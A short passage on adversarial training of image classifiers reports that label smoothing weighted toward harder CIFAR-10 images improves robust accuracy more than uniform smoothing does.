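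Hard images may not need to be removed. Lee and colleagues developed a form of label smoothing that softens labels more for harder images. On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 54.03% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 87.13%. Spreading the same total amount of smoothing equally across all images gave a robust accuracy of only 51.99%. Much of the harm therefore seems to come from training the network to be certain about hard images rather than from the images themselves.
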